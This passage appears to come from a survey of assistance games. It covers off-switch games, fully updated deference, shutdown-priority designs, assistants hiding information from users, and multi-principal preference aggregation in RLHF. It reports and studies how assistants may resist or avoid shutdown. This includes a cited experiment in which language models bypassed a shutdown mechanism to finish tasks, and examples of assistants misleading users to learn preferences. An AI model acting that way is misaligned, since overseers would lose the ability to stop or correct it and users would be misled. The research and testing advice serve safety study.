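Neth also doubts that every assistant would want to listen. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. A real assistant can only approximate Bayes' rule, and an agent that might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse free information. These points show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often it would fail. Neth accepts that assistants might almost always defer, but argues that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading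 signals are common.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about the action only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. With other sources of information, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an objection on this, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the assistant in the first example can find out the action's value by studying the human for a while, at a loss of 0.1. Studying and then deciding is worth 2.3, while waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 1.96. The assistant therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn the action's value later.

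The human loses little if the assistant learns the right answer, but there is a danger that it settles on a wrong one. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) imagines an assistant that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but does not know which colour they prefer. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. Once they answer red, it has nothing more to learn from them, so it fills the universe with red paperclips.

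In an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander also published, Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action, and the assistant may be unsure whether people will allow it. The assistant might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, for example. Russell therefore thinks it should propose to keep observing and wait for an answer, as it would with any other action. He sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

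Russell also objected that the paperclip story assumes a prior that gives every other human goal a probability of zero. If the assistant's final objective were close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule that people can currently write down would leave the assistant's average objective far from human values. He also argued that if somebody found the right rule, the assistant would no longer need an off switch, but it still would not let anyone edit the rule.

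Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Much of the evidence in earlier sections favours Yudkowsky, since an assistant may never notice that its designers left out something people care about. Russell's 0.1 per cent refers to lost value, but an objective that omits one feature in a thousand can lose far more than 0.1 per cent of the value, as Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows for fixed, incomplete objectives. Russell's argument about observing is sound for an assistant that is still uncertain and trusts the human's judgement, but it doesn't protect against one that is confidently wrong.

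Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to give such an objective to a system trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network. Russell answered that some modern systems, such as AlphaZero, still use an old-fashioned search for ways to reach a stated goal. AssistanceZero has since combined such an objective with this kind of search to help build houses in Minecraft, but the training program could check every block against the true plan.

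### When obedience costs value

Suppose a person orders coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth. The right drink scores 10 and the wrong one 0. If the tea orders are slips of the tongue, an obedient assistant scores 9 on average and one that always brings coffee scores 10. If the person wants tea on those mornings, the obedient assistant scores 10 and the other scores 9. The orders are the same in both cases, so the assistant must use its model of the person to decide whether to obey.

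*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an assistant that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences, θ, from all the orders so far and does what looks best. It proves that the second assistant earns at least as much reward on average if its model is correct. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. When people are less reliable, the eventual gain from disobeying is larger, but the assistant takes longer to learn what they want.

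An assistant with a wrong model of what people want can do worse by disobeying than by obeying. In simulations with ten possible actions, assistants whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Assistants whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

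They also recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. An assistant that uses it follows a person's first order whenever that order would be best under some θ. Being wrong about β also doesn't change its actions. A fully Bayesian assistant has neither property, though it is optimal when its model is correct.

The first of these properties gives the assistant a way to check its own model. Suppose a person orders one spoonful of sugar, but in the assistant's model every spoonful has the same value, whether positive or negative. The best choice under that model is either no sugar or as much as possible, so it can never be one spoonful. Milli and colleagues' assistant obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, could be the best choice under its model. If too many could not, it keeps obeying.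 This raised its reward when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. But if the assistant confuses two actions, as in an example by Carey, it may predict the orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action.

### A switch that works when the model is wrong

Carey's sign-error example, in which the assistant values a risky action at 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ, shows why a separate switch matters. Suppose the human can order the assistant to shut down after it has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. The faulty assistant still values the action at 2 or more, so it treats the order as a mistake and continues. The average reward remains −1.05 at best.

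If the designers instead program the assistant to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes, the human can always order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it takes the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average, compared with 1.45 for a human who allows the risky action when it is good.

That works only if the assistant cannot avoid the situation where people can give the order. Carey's faulty assistant knows that people occasionally give wrong orders, so it avoids that situation if it can. Two obvious fixes both have flaws.

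- A large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut itself down even when it is working properly, so it does nothing useful.
- A payment equal to what the assistant would have earned by continuing makes it indifferent to shutdown. It then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if doing so brings a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Carey concludes that designers should build a small, simple shutdown module whose code they can verify, and give the rest of the system a slight incentive to keep it. The module should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

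*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that maximise expected reward. In its setting, switching off earns 0 for ever, while states that people regard as catastrophic still earn a positive reward because the objective is faulty. If such a state earns 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in it is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent prefers the catastrophe to shutdown.

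### Giving shutdown orders priority

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

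No fixed reward for being off works for every job. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 3 for being off, whether or not anyone has asked it to shut down. If its current job is worth 5, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button, and if the job is worth only 2, it has a reason to press the button itself.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes making the value of shutdown depend on the instruction, so that being off is better if the human has said "shut down" and staying on is better if the human has said the opposite. An ordinary penalty for disobeying would not be enough, because an assistant facing a penalty of 1,000 would still ignore the order if the job were worth 1,200.

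The paper therefore gives up the Archimedean property, under which enough small gains always outweigh a large loss. The assistant first compares two options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction and considers the job only if they tie, so no job, however valuable, can justify evading that instruction.

An assistant that gives obeying orders absolute priority might spend all its time checking the button if it can never be quite sure that it has heard every order, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of missing one outweighs any amount of useful work. It might also avoid receiving orders, like Carey's assistant, unless the designer counts that as disobedience too. And it would have to learn the priority or be given it, which is hard to do from data about people's preferences, according to the paper.

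Written instructions do not reliably create such a priority. The paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some 2025 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what users write. None of these models was designed to be uncertain about its objective, so the experiment is evidence about the problem but does not test assistance games as a solution.

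### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the earlier assumption that the human knows the value of the action. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

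| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once and proposes only new code. Even a perfectly rational human is therefore better off when this assistant sometimes acts without waiting for approval.

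If the assistant can tell the human which kind of code it has, bypassing the human is no longer useful. The assistant can always wait, the human allows exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing that the human does not.

Partial improvements in information can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant waits for only one of the two types of code. In other games, giving the assistant one extra message to send changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. The pair earns more in each case, so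 a designer who looked only at reward would not notice that people had lost some control.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistant in a CIRL game never keeps running when an attentive human would have asked it to stop. Among other things, the human must not request needless shutdowns, and the assistant must know what the human has seen.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

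People can use an off switch well only if they know what is going on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever reduce what the human sees. Often it shows the human more instead. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and an experiment that needs it earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. If the human can't tell whether it worked, their best choice is to skip the experiment and earn 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, the human can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5.

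Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations if it could have given the human more information by taking another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for an assistant to do this.

The assistant may want to signal something it knows. Suppose a list shows six versions of a program, but only three work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which three, but it can only remove items from the list. If it removes the three that don't work, a user who picks at random will succeed every time instead of half the time.

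An assistant may also have reason to mislead a user in order to learn a preference. For example, a user choosing between two computers may care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, but little about the brand of its ordinary processor. If both computers are ordinary, the user's choice reveals only the brand preference. By making one look like a graphics machine, the assistant learns the more important preference, which helps it choose computers later.

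Finally, the assistant may want to make a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which the user then expects to be worth 4. If β is 1, the user earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The user does worse with the manual because half the time it shows a difference of only 1, which makes a mistake more likely.

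| Reason for hiding information | Does it disappear if the human plays optimally? | Does it disappear with a communication channel? |
|---|---|---|
| To signal what the assistant knows | No | Yes, if the assistant can send messages |
| To learn a preference | Yes | Yes, if the human can send messages |
| To help an error-prone human | Yes | No, because neither side has anything private to send |

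Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. For example, if the user knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, the shortened list is more informative than the full one. By this whole-policy standard, some optimal pair of human and assistant policies never needs to hide anything. But real users seldom know the policy, and a user who saw an ordinary computer labelled as a graphics machine would be misled.

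A channel may also help less in practice than in theory. The theorems assume that sending and reading messages takes no time or effort, that messages can carry everything the sender knows, and that they are always understood. But reading a long explanation takes effort, which is one reason people want summaries.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated the trade-off in a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. Before the human chooses, the assistant can hide the products that look worst to it. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant saw nothing, hiding products only reduced the reward. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. If the human chose almost at random, the best assistant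 hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

The extreme cases are simple enough to work out exactly, and they follow the same pattern.

| Products hidden | Perfect chooser, assistant sees nothing | Perfect chooser, assistant sees its quality for all five | Random chooser, assistant sees its quality for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
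| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell a perfect chooser everything it knows, the average would be 1.48. So even where hiding products helps, it is a poor substitute for sharing that information.

### Testing deference and openness

A tester should measure obedience on orders that the assistant disagrees with. An assistant that agrees with 97 per cent of orders and ignores the rest will follow 97 per cent of them without ever deferring. The tester can give people known objectives and have them stop the assistant both when it is right and when it is wrong. If the tester also records how sure the assistant is and how often it expects people to err, they can use the formula for the limit to check whether a refusal follows from those beliefs.

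The assistant's beliefs also need checking. In the first example, suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure of actions that turn out to be good only 80 per cent of the time, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. The assistant acts at once and earns 2.2 on average, but would have earned 2.78 by waiting.

The tester should also deliberately add faults, such as reversing a sign in the reward function or removing a feature that people care about, and then press the switch. Avoiding the switch should be slightly worse for the assistant in some tests and slightly better in others, since Carey's indifferent assistant behaves well in the first case but badly in the second. To test for fully updated deference, the tester can give the assistant unread records about its user, order it to shut down, and see whether it delays to read them.

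To check for hidden information, the tester needs a log of everything the assistant could have shown without extra effort. The tester then gives users and the assistant a way to send each other messages. An assistant that hid things to signal or to learn a preference should now stop. If it continues, the tester can show the full information to a random half of the users. If those users make worse choices than the other half, the assistant has a case for simplifying, though it should still tell people that it has left something out and let them see the rest. If they make better choices, the assistant was hiding information they needed.

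## Combining the objectives of several people

Members of a household or an office may share one assistant and want different things from it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case. Each person, or principal, has a reward function that the assistant cannot see. The designer chooses a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's rewards into one number, and the assistant tries to maximise that number.

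Suppose three flatmates share an assistant that orders dinner. The table shows how much each flatmate values each dinner, and its score under three common welfare functions.

| | Curry | Pizza | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | **21** | 19 | 12 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Product | 100 | **192** | 64 |

An assistant that maximises the sum orders curry. But if Chloe convinces it that curry is worth −3 to her, the sum for curry drops to 17 and the assistant orders pizza. She then gets 3 instead of 1, while the true total falls from 21 to 19. In the game with one human, the two players share a reward, so the human has nothing to gain by misleading the assistant. Here Chloe wants to maximise her own reward while the assistant maximises the total, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard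 implies that nearly every rule for combining people's objectives gives somebody a reason to mislead the assistant. The designer has to choose a rule even if everyone is honest.

### Sum, minimum or product

A gain of 1 adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, so maximizing the sum can leave one person with very little if the others gain enough. Maximizing the minimum depends only on the person who does worst, so it leads to soup, which gives Chloe 1 more than pizza but gives Ana and Ben 4 less each.

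The product responds to proportional changes in each person's reward. Going from curry to pizza cuts Ana's and Ben's rewards by a fifth and triples Chloe's, which multiplies the product by 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The two answers have the same sum, but the first has the larger product. But the product makes sense only if every reward is positive. A dinner worth −3 to each of two people has a product of 9, so it would rank above a dinner worth 2 to both, which has a product of 4.

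An assistant with one principal only has to find that person's best option. Here, the assistant needs to know how much each person prefers one dinner to another, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Knowing everyone's favourite is not enough, because the product selects pizza even though it is nobody's favourite.

### Comparing strengths of preference

People's behaviour does not provide such a scale. Chloe might act exactly the same way if all her numbers were tripled, or if each were 10 higher. Yet all three rules would choose pizza in the first case and curry in the second.

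As with a single principal, the assistant cannot infer from a person's choices whether a constant has been added to all her rewards, and it cannot infer the scale of those rewards unless it knows her rationality coefficient, β. If she picks soup over curry 95 per cent of the time, for example, the difference in reward could be about 3 with β = 1 or about 9 with β = 1/3. The assistant therefore cannot tell whether she cares a lot or makes few mistakes. Measuring β on a task with known rewards doesn't solve this, because a point in that task may matter more to one person than to another.

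Asking what people would pay has a similar weakness. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper on these games, notes that willingness to pay is hard to relate to utility when some people are wealthier than others. Ana may offer more for curry than Chloe offers for soup only because Ana has more money.

Designers therefore have to choose a convention. In part of their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards for all the options add up to one. For the flatmates, this means dividing Ana's and Ben's numbers by 22 and Chloe's by 8. The sums become 1.03 for curry, 1.10 for pizza and 0.86 for soup, so the assistant now orders pizza.

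This convention assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, so a person with mild tastes counts as much as one with a severe allergy. The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the restaurant adds a fish dish worth 8 to Chloe and nothing to the others. Chloe's total doubles, so her scaled numbers for the other dishes halve. Curry now scores 0.97, pizza 0.91 and fish 0.50, so adding fish makes the assistant switch back to ordering curry.

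Under another convention, each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0, and curry and pizza tie. A designer can at least try several scales and see whether the assistant's decision changes.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's rewards. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for someone else. Harsanyi's theorem implies that if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, with weights that never change.

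Critch and Russell (2017) give a geometric proof in *Servant of Many Masters*. For two people, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the rewards they can expect from it. The assistant can choose between two policies at random, with any probabilities, so every point on the line segment between two possible points is also possible, which makes the region of possible points convex. Any point on the region's outer edge therefore lies on a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

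The theorem does not specify the weights. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Chloe has a weight of w, the weighted sum is highest for curry when w is below 2, for pizza when w is between 2 and 8, and for soup when w is above 8. The argument is therefore compatible with the choices of all three rules in the table. Choosing w still requires comparing Chloe's preferences with the others'.

The main objection, which the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967, is that maximizing a sum of people's rewards can be unfair. Suppose there is one concert ticket, worth 1.01 to Ana and 1 to Ben. An assistant that maximizes an equally weighted sum will always give it to Ana. Many people would rather toss a coin, which gives both a chance and lowers the expected total by only 0.005. A defender of the sum can reply that if Ben minds being passed over, his reward should include that. But the assistant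 would then have to learn how people feel about the procedure as well as the outcome.

### Uncertainty about everyone at once

The assistant is also unsure what each person wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that an assistant with a probability distribution over everyone's rewards should maximise the expected value of the welfare function. It has to calculate the welfare for each possible set of rewards and then average the results, weighted by probability.

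Averaging each person's reward before combining the rewards can give the wrong answer. Suppose the assistant is choosing a film for Ana and Ben. It knows that a horror film is worth 10 to one of them and 0 to the other, but not which is which. A comedy is worth 4 to each. On average, the horror film is worth 5 to each of them, so an assistant that averaged first and then took the minimum would choose the horror film. But one of them is certain to get 0 from it, so under the minimum rule the assistant should choose the comedy.

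If the objective is the minimum or the product of people's rewards, the assistant also needs to know how their tastes are correlated. If Ana and Ben each have an even chance of liking horror films, independently of each other, the horror film's expected minimum is 2.5 and the comedy is still better. If they always share the same taste, the expected minimum is 5 and the horror film is better. The horror film's expected total is 10 however their tastes are correlated, so a designer who uses the sum can estimate each person's rewards separately, which is a practical advantage.

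### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch worked out what happens without them. Desai, Critch and Russell later built a small agent based on this result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

Suppose two principals agree on a policy before the assistant starts work, and each judges it by their own beliefs. The geometric argument still holds, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

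w₁ × E₁[reward of person 1] + w₂ × E₂[reward of person 2]

where E₁ is the average according to person 1's beliefs and E₂ the average according to person 2's. Each average is a sum over the things the assistant might observe. If person 1 thinks that observation o has probability P₁(o), then o contributes P₁(o) × E₁[reward of person 1, given o] to the first average. The assistant can choose a different action after each observation, so after seeing o it should maximise

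w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[reward of person 1, given o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[reward of person 2, given o]

The assistant in effect multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened, so people who predicted events well gain influence over what the assistant does next.

Say Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.3.

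| | Ana | Ben | Ana's new weight | Ben's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| It stays dry | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The last two columns divide each product by the total for its row. The assistant would do the same arithmetic if it were using Bayes' rule to learn which person was right. Here the arithmetic changes how much each person's wishes count, even though the weather is no evidence about whose wishes matter more.

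This change happens because the two can bet. In an example from Critch and Russell, an assistant divides a cake worth 30 to whoever gets all of it, or 20 each if two people share it. With the weights above, the assistant gives Ana the whole cake if it rains, since 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 is more than the 20 from sharing. If it stays dry, Ben gets the whole cake. Beforehand, Ana expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and Ben expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer this to a guaranteed 20.

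An assistant with fixed weights cannot offer them this deal. If the weights are roughly equal, it always shares the cake, and if they are very unequal, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. The bet can be about something that neither person cares about. In the original example, they disagree about the colour of the cake.

This result assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. People who exchange their reasons often come to agree, and then they have nothing to bet on. If Ben has seen a weather forecast that Ana hasn't, she should want to hear it first. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange.

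### Whether shifting weights are fair

The argument for the shift is that both people would choose it in advance, since each expects to be better off with it. But their estimates cannot both be right. If the chance of rain really is 0.9, Ana gets 27 on average and Ben gets 3. Together they always get 30, whereas sharing would have given them 40. They agree to the plan only because they disagree about the facts, which the philosopher Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity.

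The new weights also apply to everything the assistant does afterwards. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, Ana's weight would be 0.9. Ben would then have little say over dinner because he was wrong about the weather. Someone with less education or worse information could lose influence this way even though their needs were just as great.

A single event can permanently remove a person's influence. Desai and colleagues put their agent on a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves failed one time in five. When moves always succeeded, the agent headed for the second principal's goal at first, then turned towards the first principal's goal after eight successes. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight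 fell to zero and could not recover.

A principal who loses the bet may also stop cooperating. In the first run, simulations based on the second principal's own beliefs predicted a high reward until the agent turned, then a much lower one. A person in that position has a reason to switch the assistant off, even if they agreed to the bet.

Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that ignores one person entirely is Pareto-optimal. The weights have to give each person at least what they could get without the deal. If Ana could get 22 by buying her own assistant, she would refuse a policy of always sharing the cake but accept the bet.

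Shifting weights seem reasonable for companies or governments that negotiate a contract with expert advice and understand what they are risking. Critch's main hope for this work is that such deals would make rival states more willing to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. In a household, it is probably better to keep the weights fixed and give the assistant one forecast that is checked against what happens. Ana and Ben can still bet on the weather without risking their influence over the assistant's other decisions.

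### What pooled ratings optimise

Chatbot developers also combine the wishes of many people, usually without choosing a welfare function. They ask many raters to compare pairs of answers, pool the comparisons, and fit one reward model to them, as if a single error-prone person had made all the choices. They model these choices with the Boltzmann formula, which is called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options.

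Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, this procedure, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, learns a reward that ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule from the eighteenth century scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The learned reward gives the same ranking because the best-fitting model has to predict each answer's average win rate correctly, and in this model a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

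Suppose the three flatmates compare every pair of dinners and never make a mistake. Curry wins two thirds of its comparisons, pizza half and soup one third, so the learned reward is highest for curry. If curry made Chloe ill and were worth −100 to her, the comparisons would be the same.

In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 to one student in five and −1 to the rest. Its average value is 1.2, but four fifths of the comparisons favor answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

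Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling people's comparisons usually ranks answers by their average reward if individual rewards vary around the average with the same distribution for every answer. The distribution is different for the grant, because a few students care about it far more than they care about most other information. They also prove that no method can always recover the average reward from comparisons alone.

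The Borda count also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to B, 70 per cent prefer A to C, and 85 per cent prefer B to C. A has an average win rate of 65 per cent and B has 62.5 per cent. Adding a paraphrase of C that raters like exactly as much as C raises A's average to 67 per cent and B's to 70 per cent, so B now wins. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the learned reward can depend on how often a bad answer turned up in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

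Real reward models also have limited flexibility, so they can rank an answer below one that every rater liked less. This can happen even with the best fit to all the comparisons if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Ordinary voting rules do not produce this error. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) establishes that when people's utilities have this linear form, alignment is a problem in social choice, so results about voting rules apply directly.

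### How much average reward this loses

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion. This is the best possible average reward divided by the average reward that the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that raters follow the Boltzmann formula. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

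(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 1 this is 1.08, so the best method can guarantee at most 92 per cent of the possible reward. For β = 5 it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39 per cent.

More reliable raters make the problem worse because mistakes help show how strongly people feel, as in the office-supplies game. But pooled comparisons can hide strong feelings even when raters make mistakes. Suppose β is 5, one person in five gains 1 from answer A, and everyone else loses 0.1. A is better by 0.12 on average, but raters choose it almost exactly half the time, as they would if nobody cared.

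The table gives approximate worst-case distortions for large β. "Standard training" means fitting one reward model and training the chatbot to maximise it.

| Method | The chatbot can change freely | The chatbot must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard training | Between β and a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |

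Nash learning uses the zero-sum competition described earlier, between two versions of a model, so it needs no reward model. Its solution can be a mixture of answers. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then each answer loses to another by two to one, and Nash learning gives each one a third of the time.

The last column is more realistic, since developers normally keep the chatbot close to the original model. But these are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), whose subtitle calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that limits extreme rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the model gives before this training. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so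 the newer one is perhaps best read as a refinement of the first.

A method that does well on average can still serve some people badly. With the three flatmates, Nash learning would order curry every night, because two of the three prefer it to anything else. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the β/2 bound within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In tests on people's ratings of coffee and on artificial ratings from language models, it lowered distortion in every group examined. But somebody has to list the groups in advance, and the method needs about ten times as much data if the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of users as it would if that group made up 10 per cent.

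### Finding disagreement in the data

When nobody knows which groups matter, a developer can look for signs of disagreement in the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on unlabelled comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. Such a drop suggests that the raters are applying different standards.

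The range of scores can also guide the chatbot's choices. On test prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of their range did so 13 per cent of the time, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This method is close to the minimum rule, since an answer scores badly if any sizeable group of raters objects to it. It too could therefore reject an answer that helps most people a great deal because a few mildly dislike it.

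Asking each rater more than one question can reveal how strongly people feel. In the example where one person in five gains 1 from answer A, suppose each rater makes the same comparison twice, with independent errors. Raters would give the same answer both times in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if nobody cared. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise any welfare function, including the minimum or the product.

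This works only if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons do not improve the worst case for standard training or Nash learning, both of which pool the answers. A developer who keeps each person's answers together can also calculate the result of using the sum, the minimum or the product, and have people review the questions on which the three results differ.

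## When people have reason to misreport what they want

A designer who has chosen a rule for combining people's rewards still has to find out what those rewards are, and people who know the rule may misreport them. Suppose an assistant cooks one pot of curry for Ana and Ben. Each reports how hot they want it, from 0 to 10, and the assistant uses the average. Ana wants 0 and Ben wants 6. If both are honest, the heat is 3. If Ben says 10 instead, it is 5, closer to the 6 he wants. He would say 12 if the scale allowed it, to bring the average to exactly 6.

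Ana cannot respond by lowering her answer, since it is already at the bottom of the scale. If she wanted 4, both of them would exaggerate until she said 0 and Ben said 10. The curry would then be a 5, the same as if they had been honest. But two people who wanted 4 and 9 would also end up saying 0 and 10, and the assistant would serve them a 5 even though the average of what they wanted is 6.5.

### Misleading demonstrations

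The problem remains when the assistant watches people cook instead of asking them what they want. In their second paper on assistants with several principals, Fickinger and colleagues consider an assistant that fits one reward function to everyone's pooled demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best fit makes the assistant's expected feature totals equal the average of the demonstrators' totals. An assistant that sees Ana use no chilli and Ben use ten spoonfuls will therefore use five.

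A person who wants to pull this average towards their own target can work out what to demonstrate:

totals to demonstrate = N × [totals they want from the assistant] − [sum of everyone else's totals]

Here N is the number of demonstrators. For Ben this gives 2 × 6 − 0 = 12, as before. In a longer task the person may be unable to produce exactly these totals, so they look for the demonstration whose totals are closest in squared distance. Checking every possible demonstration would take too long, so Fickinger and colleagues solve for how often the person should take each action in each state at each step. These frequencies only have to satisfy linear constraints, which ensure that each step follows from the one before. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints takes polynomial time, and the frequencies translate directly into a policy. A cooperative human can use much the same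 calculation to teach.

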